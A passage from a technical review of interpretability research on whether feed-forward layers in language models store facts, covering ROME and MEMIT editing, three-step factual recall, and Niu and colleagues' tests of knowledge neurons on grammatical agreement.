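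ROME treats the layer's second matrix as an associative memory. The sum over neurons, $\sum_i a_i v_i$, equals the matrix product $Wk$ if $k$ lists the activations of the layer's neurons and the columns of $W$ are their values $v_i$. A key in ROME is therefore a pattern of activation across the whole layer, not one neuron's input vector.

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys that the layer already handles and the columns of $V$ the outputs that belong to them. Suppose that $W$ is the best fit, meaning that it minimises the squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$. Then it satisfies

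$$WKK^T = VK^T.$$

The edit should return a new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$ and otherwise fit the old pairs as closely as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*.$$

Introducing a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat W KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T.$$

Subtracting the first equation from this one eliminates $V$. With $C = KK^T$, what remains is $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^T$, and therefore

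$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

The formula for $\Lambda$ follows from the requirement that $\hat W k_* = v_*$. The correction is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. Because $V$ has dropped out, the correction can be computed without knowing what the layer has stored. It does require $C$, which records how strongly the neurons tend to be active and which ones are active together. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 activation vectors on Wikipedia text.

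Suppose $W$ and $C$ are both the 2×2 identity matrix, the key is $k_* = (1, 0)$ and the new value is $v_* = (0, 2)$. The old output is $(1, 0)$, so $\Lambda = (0,2) - (1,0) = (-1, 2)$. Multiplying this column by the row $(1, 0)$ and adding the result to $W$ gives

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

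| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| (0, 1), orthogonal to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), overlapping with it | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) |

The edit leaves the orthogonal key's value unchanged, but the overlapping key receives 0.6 of the correction, which with these numbers gives it exactly the new value. If the first key stood for the Space Needle and the third for another Seattle landmark, an edit placing the Space Needle in Paris would have placed the other landmark there too.

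The matrix $C$ limits this kind of damage. Suppose the key is $(1, 1)$ and the second neuron's average squared activation is four times the first's. The correction then depends four times as much on the first neuron as on the second, because the first tends to be less active in the other keys.

This algebra, like the key-value formula, holds even for a layer with random weights, since any matrix is a perfect least-squares fit to its own outputs. Evidence for stored facts therefore has to come from how an edited model behaves.

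Applying the formula to a real fact takes a key and a value. For the key, Meng and colleagues recorded the layer's activations at the last token of the subject and averaged them over several prompts with different random text before the subject. For the value, they used gradient descent to find a vector that, when substituted for the layer's output at that token, makes the model predict the new answer, such as "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

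This procedure makes it nearly certain that the model will give the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. It also means ROME never reads the old fact. A successful edit therefore shows that a middle layer can store an association in this form, but it doesn't show that the model originally stored "Seattle" there.

### How well the edits worked

*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) gives the three standard measures of an edit. Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the edited question. Generality is how often it gives that answer to rephrasings and other closely related inputs. Locality is how often its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. If the new answer were "Paris", a model that answered "Paris" to everything would score perfectly on reliability and generality but fail on locality.

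Meng and colleagues use the names efficacy, generalization and specificity for their versions of these measures. They built a dataset called CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements for researchers to insert. Each comes with two rephrasings and ten prompts about similar subjects that share the original answer. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower, for example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. For edited questions and rephrasings, success means that the new answer is more probable than the old one. For the similar subjects, the old answer must remain more probable. These are the percentages of success for GPT-2 XL:

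| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Training the model further on the new statement, called fine-tuning, either spread the new answer to similar subjects or failed when the statement was rephrased. Editing knowledge neurons hardly did better than leaving the model unedited. ROME was the only method tested that scored well on all three measures, and it did about as well on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

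The scoring is lenient, though, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. On the original wording, it was more probable by an average of 97.9 percentage points. On rephrasings the gap fell to 62.7 points, so the edit was weaker there, despite the 96.4% score.

Some of the text the edited models wrote is better evidence than the scores. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. The edit had not mentioned Loch Lomond, so the model must have combined the new location with something it already associated with Scotland. Other edits failed in ways that fit a change of vocabulary better than a change of fact. One was supposed to make a musician, Frank Jakobsen, a player of pastoral music, but GPT-2 XL then wrote about pastoral landscapes and novels, and GPT-J described him grazing livestock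 in meadows. The optimisation had targeted the word "pastoral", and the models used it in its more common sense.

ROME's edits also fail the reversal test that Niu and colleagues would apply. Changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is in" does not change what it predicts after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the second prompt needs a separate edit.

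Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over best to rephrasings around layer 18, within the region tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this match as confirmation of their account. Later tests have cast doubt on that account. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the best layers to edit are often not the ones tracing identifies. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that edits suppress the old fact without erasing it.

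ROME was meant for one fact at a time, and when researchers apply it repeatedly to GPT-J, it begins to fail at 32 edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a successor, MEMIT, that inserts thousands of facts together. It replaces the strict requirement $\hat W k_* = v_*$ with a compromise that minimises the total error over old and new pairs. If $K_1$ holds the new keys, $R$ holds the differences between the desired outputs and the current ones, and $C_0$ summarises the old keys, the change to the matrix is

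$$\Delta = R K_1^T (C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}.$$

In the small example, with $C_0$ as the identity, this would move the output for $(1,0)$ only halfway to its target, to $(0.5, 1)$. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, six in GPT-J, each supplying a share of the change still required. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, it scored 98.9% on reliability, 88.6% on generality and 73.7% on locality, which was 83.5% before editing. ROME scored about 50% on all three, no better than choosing at random between the old and new answers. MEMIT thus made editing practical on a larger scale, but it no longer relied on changing a single layer.

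### Recall in three steps

A feed-forward layer at the subject's position can't use the words that follow, because GPT-style attention covers only the current and earlier tokens. In "Beats Music is owned by", the layer's output at "Music" is therefore the same whether the prompt goes on to ask for the company's owner, its founder or its location. The layer can at most supply many associations at once, from which a later step selects. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, worked out how that selection happens in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts for each model that the model completes correctly.

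They first used a technique they call attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions for a few consecutive layers at a time. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention from the last position to the other words, which express the relation, reduced the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before the critical information about the subject does.

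Next, Geva and colleagues examined what the subject's vector contains by the time attention reads it. They scored the vector against the vocabulary as if it were the model's final output, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, removed common words and measured the share that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50% at the subject's last token. It fell by about 88% when they zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers, and by less than 30% when they did the same to attention.

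This is good evidence that early feed-forward layers add material related to the subject, but the measure counts associated words rather than facts. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A list like this could come from a store of facts or from a record of which words appear in similar texts.

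In the last step, the model picks out the answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the last position whose top token was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was not simply copying the most prominent word there. Extraction also depended on the earlier enrichment, because when attention received the subject's vectors from early layers instead, it extracted the answer up to 50% less often.

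Geva and colleagues summarise the process in three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the vector at the last token of the subject with many associated attributes.
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention at the last position uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector.

This account keeps the central claim of the storage view, that feed-forward weights contribute information about a subject when the model processes its name. It also explains why ROME works at the subject's last token, since attention later retrieves what the edit adds there. But the feed-forward layers provide a mixture of associations rather than a complete fact triple, and the relation determines the answer only when attention selects from that mixture.

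Facts might also be stored outside the feed-forward layers. For 30.2% of the successful extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) whose weights link the subject to the answer. The test is approximate because it applies those weights to plain token embeddings, not to the enriched vectors that a head receives. Still, it suggests that some of the association is stored in the weights of attention layers, which the original storage view treated as a way of copying information.

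More recent work also complicates the first step. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for minimal sets of layers to process the subject, meaning sets that are enough for the model to answer correctly but stop working if any layer is removed. To test a set on a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they replaced the activations in the layers outside the set with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates, then checked whether the model still answered "German". The main sets averaged about five layers in Llama 3.1 8B and about seven in Qwen3 8B, not counting the embedding, and the layers were often not consecutive. For about 80% of the facts in each model, a different and usually deeper set of layers also worked.

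Hochman and colleagues conclude that it is "simplistic and misleading" to view facts as stored in specific feed-forward layers. But their experiment swaps whole blocks, so it can't separate the effects of the feed-forward layers from those of the attention layers in the same blocks. They also don't know whether the model uses the alternative sets in normal operation or only when an experiment forces it to.

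## The case for token expression patterns

Niu and colleagues tested the storage view by applying its methods to grammar. If a search for knowledge neurons works as well on the choice between "this" and "these" as on the capital of Canada, a successful search can't by itself show that a model has stored a fact. They took their sentences from BLiMP, which has 1,000 English minimal pairs for each construction, and used three kinds of agreement: determiner with noun ("those horses", not "that horses"), subject with verb, and pronoun with the person it refers to ("Katherine can't help herself"). They searched for neurons in BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, then tested ROME on LLaMA-2 and GPT-2 XL.

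### One neuron for singular, one for plural

The main experiment uses 1,000 sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", with the determiner blanked out for BERT to fill in. The noun after the blank determines whether the missing word should be singular or plural. The sentences contain 283 pairings of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those". Niu and colleagues put each pairing into all 1,000 sentences, to vary the context while keeping the two words fixed, and ran Dai and colleagues' search on the results.

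Two neurons stood out. Neuron 1094 in layer 9 came up for every pairing with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Neuron 2096 in layer 10 came up only for singular pairings. The main text puts its share at 93% for "this" and 75% for "that", while the appendix has 88% and 81%. (The layer numbers start at zero, so these are the tenth and eleventh of BERT's twelve layers.)

The full list includes less clear-cut neurons. One in the last layer came up for 92% of pairings with "this" and 90% with "that", more consistently than the singular neuron Niu and colleagues chose. They left it out because it also came up strongly for 3% of pairings with "these", and because suppressing it didn't separate singular from plural well. Another neuron came up for about a third of pairings with "this" and a third with "these", but hardly ever with "that" or "those", so it may have more to do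 with nearness than number.

The small number of neurons also depends on which word is missing. The appendix lists dozens of neurons for the singular alone when BERT has to supply the noun instead of the determiner. English has only four demonstratives but thousands of nouns, so many of those neurons may simply promote particular nouns.

### Plural, or just often plural

To find out what the two neurons do, Niu and colleagues set each one to zero and measured the probability of 24 words that can stand before a noun. Their measure of change divides by the smaller of the two probabilities:

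$$\text{change} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{\min(p_{\text{after}},\, p_{\text{before}})} .$$

A change of +100% therefore means that the probability doubled, and −100% means that it halved.

Suppressing the plural neuron made every word that requires a plural noun less likely, including "two", "several" and "various", and made most words that require a singular noun more likely. Suppressing the singular neuron had roughly the opposite effect, but a weaker one. The search had used only the four demonstratives, so the plural neuron affects more than the words used to find it. Its effect doesn't depend on the plural ending "-s" either, because the search found the same two neurons for irregular nouns such as "mice". Suppressing them also had similar effects when an adjective separated the determiner from the noun.

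Although the results so far fit a neuron for grammatical number, turning off the plural neuron also affected words that no agreement rule covers. The probability of "scattered" fell significantly, even though "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Smaller changes affected "any", "all" and "unified", as well as "single", "sole" and "unique", which can all precede a plural noun (as in "sole breadwinners"). People use each of these words more often with one number than with the other. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and they state on their conference poster that the two neurons are not neurons for grammatical number.

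This is the model case of a token expression pattern. Anyone can see that the neuron has something to do with plurals, but the set of words it affects is not the set that the rule covers. LLaMA-2 may contain an even better case. The appendix lists neuron 5279 in layer 30 for singular nouns and also for plural verbs, which are opposites in grammar. They are alike in form, though, because neither ends in "-s": compare "store" with "stores", and "run" with "runs". The neuron is on the list for "himself" too, where the plural would be "themselves". A neuron that promotes words without a final "s" would explain all of this, and no grammar book has a category for it. (It is not on the list for "herself", so the explanation may be wrong.)

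However, the drop in the probability of "scattered" doesn't establish that neuron 1094 encodes co-occurrence. BERT's task is to give each word a realistic probability, and "scattered" is more likely before a plural noun. Even if the neuron encoded only grammatical number, later parts of the network would use that information to predict every word whose frequency depends on number, so removing it should make "scattered" less likely. The drop is therefore consistent with both a co-occurrence neuron and a neuron that encodes only number. The two could be distinguished by when the neuron fires, rather than by which words change when it is suppressed.

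Niu and colleagues could reply that the rule adds nothing, because frequency explains the changes in all the words while the rule explains only some of them. This appeal to simplicity is reasonable, but it describes the neuron's effects and doesn't settle what the neuron represents.

Newer models show a similar mixture of definition and tendency. A sister is female by definition, while a nurse is female only by stereotype. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, used the same gradient method to find the neurons behind stereotyped answers in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. Zeroing the top 50 in Llama cut the average probability of the stereotyped answer from 68% to 47%, measured against two alternatives. It also cut the probability of the correct answer on questions of definition from 91% to 80%. The neurons that link nurses to women evidently also help link sisters to women.

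### Putting grammar and facts on one scale

Niu and colleagues then compared how localised grammar and facts are. Two of their measures come from Dai and colleagues' procedure: the number of neurons kept when the threshold is 70% of prompts, and the threshold needed to keep two to five neurons. Because both depend on arbitrary thresholds, Niu and colleagues added a third measure that doesn't.

For each of $n$ prompts, list the attribution scores of all neurons as one long vector and scale it to length one. Put these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $Y$, and let $\sigma_1$ be its largest singular value. The measure is

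$$R_1^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1} .$$

$\sigma_1^2$ measures how much of the $n$ vectors lies along a single shared direction. The score is 1 ($\sigma_1^2 = n$) when all the prompts rely on the same neurons in the same proportions, and 0 ($\sigma_1^2 = 1$) when no two prompts share any neurons. For two prompts, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so the patterns $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ score 0.6.

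Niu and colleagues conclude that grammar and facts fall in the same range. These are the lowest and highest values in their appendix for determiner-noun agreement and for the relations in ParaRel, the dataset of facts that Dai and colleagues used:

| | Neurons at the 70% bar | Final bar | $R_1^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, grammar | 1.9–9.8 | 62–78% | 0.55–0.67 |
| BERT, facts | 0.2–29.0 | 52–96% | 0.21–0.87 |
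| GPT-2, grammar | 0.1–1.3 | 45–62% | 0.15–0.24 |
| GPT-2, facts | 1.5–42.1 | 65–95% | 0.27–0.76 |
| LLaMA-2, grammar | 3.4–4.9 | 44–48% | 0.24–0.48 |
| LLaMA-2, facts | 0.0–18.1 | 36–80% | 0.16–0.80 |

The conclusion holds for BERT, although the values for facts vary so much there that almost any value would fall within their range. It fails for GPT-2, where the ranges for facts and grammar don't overlap on any of the three measures. Prompts about the same fact share more of their neurons than prompts about the same determiner-noun pairing. In LLaMA-2, the grammar values lie within the range for facts, but the final bar for grammar is near the bottom of that range.

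The figures for individual relations are also suspect. For BERT and GPT-2, the relation codes and the neuron counts beside them are both in alphabetical order, with the counts sorted as text (1.512, then 10.462, then 2.008). Somebody probably sorted the counts without their labels. This wouldn't affect the ranges, but it means readers can't look up how localised a particular relation is.

Niu and colleagues also compared the depth of knowledge neurons and agreement neurons. Earlier work on BERT had placed grammar in lower layers than meaning, and Dai and colleagues had found their knowledge neurons near the top. Niu and colleagues found the agreement neurons there too, so depth doesn't separate the two kinds of information in BERT. This may partly reflect the method, because a search that scores neurons by their effect on the output word is likely to favour neurons close to the output, whatever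 the word is. In GPT-2, by contrast, 11 of the 14 neurons listed for singular nouns are in the first layer.

### Large changes in probability, few changes of answer

Suppressing neurons can change word probabilities a lot with little effect on the model's answers. When Niu and colleagues suppressed the determiner neurons in BERT, "this" gained 316% and "that" 208%, while "these" lost 124% and "those" 158%. On their measure, a 316% gain makes a word about four times as likely, and a 124% loss makes it less than half as likely. The share of sentences in which BERT preferred the correct determiner fell only from 100% to 94.8%. On three harder sets, with irregular nouns or an intervening adjective, it fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points.

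Both results can be true because BERT's initial predictions are very confident. Together, the changes for "this" and "these" shift the odds between them by a factor of about nine. If the odds initially favour "these" by 100 to 1, the edit reduces them to about 11 to 1, so "these" is still the more likely word.

For facts, Niu and colleagues cite the reliability scores in *Editing Large Language Models*, which measure how often an edit produces the intended new answer. On the CounterFact dataset, editing knowledge neurons scored 47.86% for Google's T5-XL and 1.66% for GPT-J. On a second dataset, zsRE, the scores were 22.51% and 11.34%. Niu and colleagues say that information is concentrated in these neurons, but that the rest of the model determines the final output.

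### Causal traces of grammar

Meng and colleagues traced facts to an early feed-forward site at the subject and a late attention site at the end of the prompt. Niu and colleagues repeated the tracing in GPT-2 XL with sentences that test grammatical agreement. In one, they corrupted "these" in "Rebecca was criticizing these good" and measured the probability of "documentaries". In another, they corrupted the subject of "The key to the cabinets" and measured the probability of "is". Neither trace had clear early and late sites.

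Averages over many sentences showed similar results. The division disappeared for determiner-noun agreement. For subject-verb agreement it was faint and in the reverse order from facts, with attention mattering most around layer 25 and feed-forward layers between layers 30 and 35.

A defender of storage could say that this is expected. *But is it really in Rome?*, a LessWrong post about the limits of ROME, explains that tracing won't show decisive layers when the output isn't a fact. On that reading, the grammar traces confirm that the early site is special to facts. But Niu and colleagues argue that many facts lack the division too. They reproduce an example from Meng and colleagues' own paper in which feed-forward layers matter at both sites, and even their average over facts shows some feed-forward effect at the late site, though a weaker one.

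The trace for "documentaries" is poor evidence either way. GPT-2 XL gives that word a probability of about 0.00006 even when nothing is corrupted, because a person can criticise many good things, so the trace shows only tiny changes in probability. The facts Meng and colleagues traced had an average probability of 27%. "These" is also only one word away from the end of the prompt, which leaves little room for separate sites. The subject-verb trace is more convincing, with probabilities for "is" of up to about 0.3.

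### Canada, a toothache and the taxi drivers

ROME is harder to criticize than neuron suppression because it nearly always changes the model's answer. Niu and colleagues therefore tested how far the change spreads, using two new criteria. Symmetry applies to one-to-one relations. If an edit changes the model's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, its answer for the country whose capital is Rome should change to Canada. Synonymy requires the change to hold when words are replaced with equivalent ones.

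One edit to GPT-2 XL changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy" and continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada's federalist system of government". Another edit replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" in "To treat my toothache, I should see a dentist". The model then recommended a lawyer for a toothache, but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" or "odontalgia".

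To measure this at scale, they built tests from ParaRel. For symmetry, they used 234 facts of the form "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and 703 of the form "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". In each of the 568 synonymy tests, they changed a person's field of work, for instance from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether the model then gave "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher" after "Anaxagoras is a".

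| Model | Test | Edited prompt | New criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Synonymy, field of work | 99.82% | 52.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Symmetry, "is the capital of" | 96.37% | 23.71% |
| GPT-2 XL | Symmetry, "the capital of … is" | 99.79% | 25.17% |
| LLaMA-2 | Synonymy, field of work | 100% | 58.36% |
| LLaMA-2 | Symmetry, "is the capital of" | 100% | 33.40% |
| LLaMA-2 | Symmetry, "the capital of … is" | 100% | 33.64% |

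These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how an unedited model would score. Success only means that the new answer is more probable than the old one, which will sometimes be true before any edit. On CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues scored in a similar way, unedited GPT-2 XL scored 22.2%. If the baseline here is similar, a symmetry score of 24% means that the edit had practically no effect on the reversed sentence. The synonymy score of 52% is more likely to reflect a real but partial transfer. That transfer may also be an easy one, because "linguist" and "linguistics" share most of their letters and probably have similar vectors.

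The failures follow closely from how ROME corrects the output for a single key. "Tooth pain" produces a different key from "toothache", so the correction reaches it only as far as the two keys overlap. The reversed prompt begins with "Rome" and doesn't contain "Canada", so the edited key can't come up before the model answers. The symmetry test therefore shows that ROME doesn't rewrite a whole fact. It can't show whether the model ever stored the original fact, perhaps with a separate copy for each direction. It is also debatable whether a store of knowledge has to work in reverse.

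In the third example, Niu and colleagues changed "are" to "is" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but still wrote "are" after "The pilots near the dancers". They conclude that ROME changes only the exact association between particular tokens and does not change the rule for subject-verb agreement.

"Exact" is too strong, since the change was attached to "the authors" and carried over from the taxi drivers to the dancers. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports something similar for facts. Methods that locate a fact and then edit it are often sensitive only to changes in the subject, so an edit can give the wrong result when the question about that subject changes. We would also expect this from a layer that processes the subject before the rest of the question arrives.

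In this example, Niu and colleagues count it against ROME that a grammar edit about authors leaves pilots unchanged, though for a factual edit, leaving other subjects unchanged would count in its favor as locality. They could fairly answer that the two cases differ, because every landmark has its own location but there is no separate agreement rule for authors. If ROME had found where the model stores the rule, changing it should have affected every plural subject. However, ROME was designed to change one subject at a time, so it would probably miss a general rule even if a feed-forward layer stored one.

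### Two arguments in one

Niu and colleagues draw two conclusions from these experiments, and it helps to separate them. The first is that what feed-forward layers hold is not knowledge:

1. To know a fact is to accept it in equivalent forms, including the reversed sentence and a sentence with synonyms. To know a rule is to apply it to all the cases it covers and no others.
2. When researchers edit the weights that supposedly hold a fact, the change usually fails to reach the equivalent forms. When they suppress the neurons that supposedly hold a rule, words outside the rule change too.
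3. So these weights and neurons hold neither facts nor rules, but patterns in which tokens the model produces.

The second is that a key-value memory is too simple a model of how language models work:

1. If a model answered by looking up an entry in a feed-forward layer, changing that entry would change the answer.
2. Suppressing the neurons that the search identifies seldom changes the answer.
3. Attention and feed-forward layers divide the work differently for different kinds of prompt.
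4. So an explanation has to cover the whole circuit, including attention.

One can accept either conclusion without the other. Chen and colleagues accept most of the second in *Knowledge Localization* but still think that models store facts. Someone else could agree that the layers hold only token patterns but maintain that they work just like a memory for those patterns. Geva and colleagues proposed roughly this in 2020, and Niu and colleagues describe their own view as a return to those findings.

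The first argument is weakest in the step from its second premise to its conclusion. An edit that fails to spread may have changed only part of what the model uses. If the association from Canada to Ottawa and the association from Ottawa to Canada are in different places, changing one will leave the other intact, and we could still say that a model with both knows the capital. Niu and colleagues hold that knowledge can't be divided this way. They appeal to a philosophical standard that replacing a term with an equivalent one should preserve the truth of a sentence. They call talk of knowledge in these layers a misbegotten metaphor.

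The second argument depends less on definitions and leads to a practical recommendation. Hase and colleagues had found that tracing doesn't reveal the best layer to edit, and concluded that understanding a model's mechanism may not always help to change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues accept the finding but not the conclusion. They think the understanding was incomplete because it didn't go beyond the feed-forward layers. They admit that methods for finding circuits were still ad hoc and had covered only a few tasks.

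### What a shared search can show

Niu and colleagues suggest that grammar and facts may rely on the same mechanism, since the same search finds neurons for both. The search is too permissive to support this, because it returns a few neurons for almost any word that a model predicts. Ariyama found that it does so even when the model's weights are random. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used the same kind of attribution score to study how models spell words letter by letter. It counted a neuron as a knowledge neuron for a letter position if it ranked in the top 1% for at least 75% of 1,000 tokens. Few people would take such neurons as evidence that models spell words and recall facts by the same mechanism.

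According to *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, the internal signal that researchers use to identify neurons affects which ones they find. Two searches may therefore give similar results partly because they use the same signal.

The permissiveness of the search weakens Dai and colleagues' argument more than Niu and colleagues'. Dai and colleagues' argument requires a successful search to be evidence of a stored fact, and the experiments on grammar show that it isn't. But the same weakness prevents Niu and colleagues from inferring a shared mechanism. They compare the number of neurons, their consistency and their layers, and two mechanisms could match on all three without sharing a neuron. Niu and colleagues write only that the results "may suggest" a common mechanism.

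### Weak effects and storage spread over many neurons

Switching off one of BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons changes 5.2% of answers, which could be a sign of how much that neuron matters. But this result is not evidence against a fact or rule being spread over hundreds of neurons, or having backups of the kind Chen and colleagues had described.

*GKnow* shows that the effect of zeroing neurons depends on how many are zeroed. Before any ablation, Llama's top choice was the stereotyped answer on 78.75% of the relevant prompts. Veloso and Schütze found that zeroing ten neurons lowered this only to 77.50%, but zeroing 50 lowered it to 52.50%. If they had stopped at ten, they might have concluded that these neurons seldom affect the answer.

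For grammar, the best comparison is *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, in which Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on all 67 constructions in BLiMP. Their units are entries of the residual stream after each layer, which combine the output of attention and feed-forward layers, so the results don't bear directly on feed-forward neurons. For each construction, they found the 1% of units whose activations best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, set them to zero and tested the model on new sentences. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop was 20.91 points in Gemma, a Google model, but only 4.13 in GPT-2 XL, where 1% is 768 units, and 0.76 in DeepSeek. In most of these models, then, even hundreds of well-chosen units account for only a small part of grammatical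 ability.

Niu and colleagues argued against the claim that two to five neurons hold a fact, and weak effects do refute that claim. A defender could answer that the fact is spread over many neurons and layers. That would support Niu and colleagues' second conclusion, that locating and rewriting an entry is not a good description of what an edit does. But their first conclusion, that the layers don't store knowledge, doesn't follow, because knowledge can be spread out.

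Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found evidence that a model's internal patterns can fit linguistic categories. Different constructions that test determiner-noun agreement shared 69% of their units on average, and those that test subject-verb agreement shared 40%. Different kinds of agreement shared between 15% and 23% with one another, but only 6% to 8% with constructions that don't involve agreement. The models thus seem to treat agreement as a category, much as linguists do, and the pattern recurred in Russian and Chinese. The match is only partial, though. Constructions that linguists group under quantifiers or irregular forms shared few units. And when the researchers swapped a noun or verb for another that changed only the meaning, 13% of the units that responded were also agreement units, not far below the 15% to 23% shared between different kinds of agreement.

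### How far three models generalise

The clearest results come from BERT, because the other two models process text from left to right. In "those horses", such a model has to predict the determiner before the noun appears. Niu and colleagues could therefore test these models only on constructions where the word to predict comes later. For determiner-noun agreement, they had the models predict the noun. The neurons for this task are numerous and, in GPT-2, less consistent than those for facts.

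Suppressing neurons worked better for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2. Suppressing the singular neurons made singular verbs such as "runs" less likely and left plural ones almost unchanged, and suppressing the plural neurons had a stronger effect. The effects were weaker throughout in LLaMA-2, which Niu and colleagues attribute to its size, because each neuron matters less in a model that has more of them. If they are right, evidence from single neurons should be even weaker in today's much larger models, for both token patterns and stored facts.

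The results for ROME depend less on BERT, since GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 failed the same tests. LLaMA-2 did better on all of them, by six points on synonymy and eight to ten on symmetry. With only two models, which also differ in size, training data and architecture, we can't tell whether that is a trend.

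## The case that the layers select and route information held elsewhere

If a feed-forward layer only selects or amplifies an answer, the answer should already be in the residual stream when the layer reads it. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh checked for this at the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small. Other researchers have asked where answers would be stored if feed-forward layers only select or amplify them, and whether attention contributes more to recall than the storage view allows. Defenders of the storage view have replied with calculations of how many facts a feed-forward layer can hold, and with experiments in which such layers do hold facts.

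### The last layer of GPT-2 Small

Balogh recorded every neuron in the layer while the model processed 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia, and described 27 neurons individually. Seven fire on most ordinary text and stop firing at particular kinds of break, which for one of them is the boundary between clauses. The other 20 act mainly on the 11% of tokens, such as word fragments, where the model's prediction is very uncertain. Five push the prediction towards very common words like "the" and "in", ten lower the scores of wrong candidates, and five respond to boundaries such as paragraph breaks. Balogh could not interpret the remaining 3,000 or so neurons individually.

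The number of active neurons among the seven predicts whether the layer helps. When none fires, the layer raises the probability of the actual next token by 18.7 percentage points on average. When all seven fire, it lowers that probability by 2.0 points. The break-even point is between four and five active neurons, and nearly nine in ten tokens have five or more, where the layer does slight harm. On most text, then, the earlier layers have already made a good prediction, and the last feed-forward layer makes a large difference only where they have not.

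The neurons have less control than Balogh's name for this arrangement, a "routing program", implies. One neuron marks the difficult tokens especially clearly, but setting it to zero changes the model's perplexity by less than 0.1%. Zeroing all 20 neurons that work on such tokens raises perplexity by only 2.1%. Balogh accepts that the program is diagnostic and not causal, meaning that it describes when the layer's behaviour changes but doesn't identify what changes it.

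To test the storage view directly, Balogh applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of them were among the 27 neurons already described, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Chance is too weak a baseline, as Balogh concedes, because neurons with large effects on every prediction will rank highly for facts too. The repetition across prompts is better evidence, since eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts and account for nearly all of the overlap. A neuron that ranks highly for both "Paris" and "Jupiter" is a poor candidate for storing either fact. But on average, about 13 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt were not among the 27, and those could still differ from fact to fact.

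Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 points on average. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts and fell noticeably for only one. Ablating attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points. Balogh concludes that these neurons push the output towards common words and interfere with an answer that attention has already supplied.

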